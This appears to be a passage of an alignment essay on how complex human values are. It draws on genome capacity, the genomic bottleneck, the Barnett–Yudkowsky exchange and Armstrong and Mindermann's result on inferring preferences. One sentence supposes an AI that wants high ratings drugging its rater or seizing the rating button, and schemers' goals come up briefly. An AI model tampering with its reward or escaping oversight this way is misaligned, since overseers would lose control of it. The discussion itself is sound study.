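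### What the genome can hold

The genome might seem to give an upper limit on the information in human values. Kolmogorov's 1965 paper discussed how much hereditary information is needed to reproduce a particular species of cockroach. Counting every form of life that has ever existed gives an upper limit of under 100 bits, which Kolmogorov called "ridiculously low". This count measures only the information needed to pick the species from a list, not the information needed to build a cockroach.

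He found the probabilistic approach no better. One version needs a probability for every possible form of life, and nobody knows where those probabilities would come from. Another treats the animal's traits as nearly independent random variables. The way mutations occur supports this assumption, but natural selection favours traits that fit together, so the traits are not independent. He thought the algorithmic measure was correct in principle, though hard to estimate.

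The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each pair is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, for a total capacity of 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. This capacity is combinatorial information, but it is also an upper limit, apart from a constant, on the K of any particular human genome.

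It is not an upper limit on the K of an adult's values. If V stands for those values, then

K(V) ≤ K(genome) + K(everything else that shaped the person) + c.

The second term covers the egg cell that reads the genome, the chemistry of development, the person's language and upbringing, and chance. Even traits that all humans share may depend on these factors. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) describes a process called developmental compression. Suppose a step in development needs a chemical signal that the genome encodes. If the environment reliably supplies the same signal, the genome can lose its instructions for making it and the trait will still develop.

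Biologists also disagree about whether the genome resembles a program. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes it as a compressed model of the organism, encoded by evolution and decoded as each individual develops. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) rejects comparisons of the genome to a blueprint or an algorithm. The 800-megabyte figure holds either way, because it is based only on the number of letters. But anyone who treats it as a program length also has to count a description of the cell that runs the program.

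### What the genome specifies about the brain

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Since the genome is too small to hold a list of the brain's connections, it has to encode them in compressed form, a constraint Zador called the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the sizes in worms and humans. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of all their possible connections has about 91,000 entries, which would easily fit into its genome of about 200 million bits. A list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, over 100,000 times the capacity of the human genome. The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours".

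Shuvaev and colleagues tested how far such rules can compress a working network. They gave each neuron in an artificial network a binary label, and trained a much smaller "genomic" network to compute the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. In one test, the large network had about 600,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits. With weights generated by a genomic network of about 2,000 parameters, it got 94% of new digits right without further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance.

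This shows that a network's K can be far below the number of bits in its list of weights, so the 10^15 bits for the cortex are a poor guide to the K of anything the brain does. The compressed network was also specialised, and learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a network that started from scratch.

The genome may still be unable to specify particular values directly. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner gives the example of the fear of death. People learn the concept of death, and its location probably varies between brains, so the genome cannot contain instructions for a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. The genome can use the senses, whose wiring is predictable. It could, for example, connect a detector for cute faces to cells in the retina. Turner infers that values come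 from fairly simple innate circuits together with learning.

Turner also considers whether learned concepts form in predictable places relative to simpler ones, such as detectors of edges and shapes. One objection is that the brains of people born blind develop very differently, so a circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in the usual place would fail in them. Turner puts the chance that the genome can detect several such thoughts at about 3%.

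Some commenters thought this was too pessimistic. Long before complex brains existed, animals had systems that regulated hunger, mating and responses to danger, and the genome could attach learned concepts to signals from these systems. Another suggestion was that the genome specifies a crude detector, which only has to match the right concept early in life, before the learned concept takes over its role. Imprinting works like this in young birds. If these commenters are right, a short innate rule can pick out a complicated concept that the animal has not yet learned.

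A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, but describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. How complex values are therefore depends on whether "values" means the circuits or what they lead to after decades of experience.

### Short descriptions for those who already know people

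A short description may be enough to specify human values to a system that already models people, just as one may be enough to specify a schemer's goal within its world model. If W is a detailed model of people and V is their values, K(V|W) may be small even when K(V) is large.

The original claim allows for this. Arbital says only that there is no simple "non-meta" solution, so the claim doesn't apply to an AI that works out its goal by studying people. Another Arbital entry says that a rule that would output human values once an AI had enough evidence could plausibly be much shorter than the values themselves. It adds that, as of 2017, critics had quickly refuted every formal proposal for such a rule.

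Language models changed the argument because they learn a great deal about people. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett recalled that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard to write a function that measures how good any outcome is, and also hard to make an AI care about that function. Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made the first task look much easier. It gave sensible answers to ethical questions, usually did what people meant rather than just what they said, and would answer anyone who asked. On this view, the complexity of value shows only that nobody can program values by hand, so an AI has to learn them.

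Yudkowsky answered that an AI can know a value without pursuing it. He said his claim had always been about how much has to get into an AI's preferences, and that he had never doubted a very capable AI could predict what people want. He also denied that one can simply connect an AI to a function that rates outcomes, because the ratings have to reach the AI in some physical form. If a person gives them by pressing a button, an AI that wants high ratings might drug the person or take control of the button. Barnett had not claimed that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he expected that supervisors could keep control of the ratings, partly because judging a result is easier than producing it.

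Someone else in the discussion compared the problem to breeding cells for growing meat. Suppose the cells need 500 particular gene variants, and a laboratory gets a file listing all of them but has no way to edit genes. A very short program can now use the file to output the right genome, but the cells are no more likely to acquire the variants than before.

This analogy identifies the missing premise in Barnett's argument. K(V|W) is the length of a program that can read W, but developers do not write an AI's goals as programs of that kind. A low K(V|W) makes the right goal more likely only if training tends to turn concepts that are easy to point to into goals. In the debate about schemers, estimates of how much information it takes to point to a goal inside a trained model also depend on whether training does this. The analogy assumes that developers have no influence over which concepts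 guide the AI, which may be too pessimistic. GPT-4 usually did what people intended, so training had given developers at least some influence.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now rely less on K. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that human concepts may have "short words in an AI's mental dictionary". But it argues that an AI might end up with drives only loosely related to those concepts, and that caring in exactly the right way is "a narrow target". This argument combines a count of possible drives with a claim about what training does. A low K(V|W) does not refute it, and a high K(V) would support it only with a premise about training.

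### Planners and rewards

To point to values inside a model of people, an AI also has to know which part of the model represents them. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* notes that training a model only to predict people well does not solve this, because a good prediction need not mention values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations does not help.

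They assume that an AI already knows a person's policy, π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. The AI's task is to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and accounts for all the person's mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Consider a chess player who often blunders. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and plays badly, but several others fit her moves equally well:

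- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these moves whatever the reward is.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to make exactly these moves.
- She wants to avoid exactly these moves, and her planner always picks the worst action.
- She wants to lose, and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever she wants, with the usual blunders.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs "degenerate". The proof that they are simple has two steps. Any compatible pair can be turned into π by a short routine that applies the planner to the reward, so K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R). In the other direction, a short routine can build each degenerate pair from π. For example, the planner that ignores the reward is just π with an unused input. Together these steps give

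K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest. The constant c is the cost of the conversions in the chosen programming language. Since K depends on the language, Armstrong and Mindermann require one in which c is small, which they call a reasonable language.

Reversing both the planner and the reward in the natural explanation gives the last explanation on the list, in which the player wants to lose. This also adds at most c bits. Either explanation could be the shorter, so K gives no reliable way to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite.

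The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair, but not that they are simpler than the right one. Suppose c is 100 bits. If the right pair is the simplest, it could be up to 100 bits shorter than a degenerate pair, and a prior that weights each pair by 2^(−K) would give it up to 2^100 times the weight of the degenerate pair. If the right pair is 50,000 bits longer than the simplest, the same prior gives each degenerate pair at least 2^49,900 times the weight of the right one. The conclusion that simplicity misleads therefore depends on the right pair being much more complex than the simplest, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture.

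Their main reason is that the right pair has to specify which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The right pair has to classify this effect as a bias and specify its exact size, which seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier answers, so π alone does not appear to determine what is rational. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive wants from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

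One critic replied that none of this shows that the right pair is more complex than the simplest one. The policy is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it may be to specify a set of desires and a flawed way of planning. The critic added that the same argument would imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, which few people conclude. The history of the universe can be split into laws and starting conditions, and in one degenerate split the universe starts empty and the laws list everything that happens.

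Armstrong answered that the right pair contains information the degenerate ones lack. An example is that paying more because of a random number is a mistake, while paying more for better chocolate is not. He said two bits would be enough to rule out the standard degenerate pairs, but others almost as bad would take their place. Another commenter thought physics might really work by simple laws acting on a starting state, but would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that they tried to maximise. If they don't, the shortest program for human behaviour may not contain a planner and a reward at all.

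Penalising running time does not help, because the planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only the reward's complexity or only the planner's does not help either, because one degenerate pair has the simplest possible reward and the others have very simple planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational. What people say about their own mistakes does not remove this need, because their statements are part of the policy, and treating them as honest is itself a normative assumption.

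How a person reaches a decision may reveal more about what they want than the decision itself. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want Bob's money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. If she decided by working out the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money. If she went by Bob's confident behaviour, which suggests that he has the better hand, she probably wants him to win. The two algorithms produce the same policy. To tell which one Alice used, an observer still has to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.
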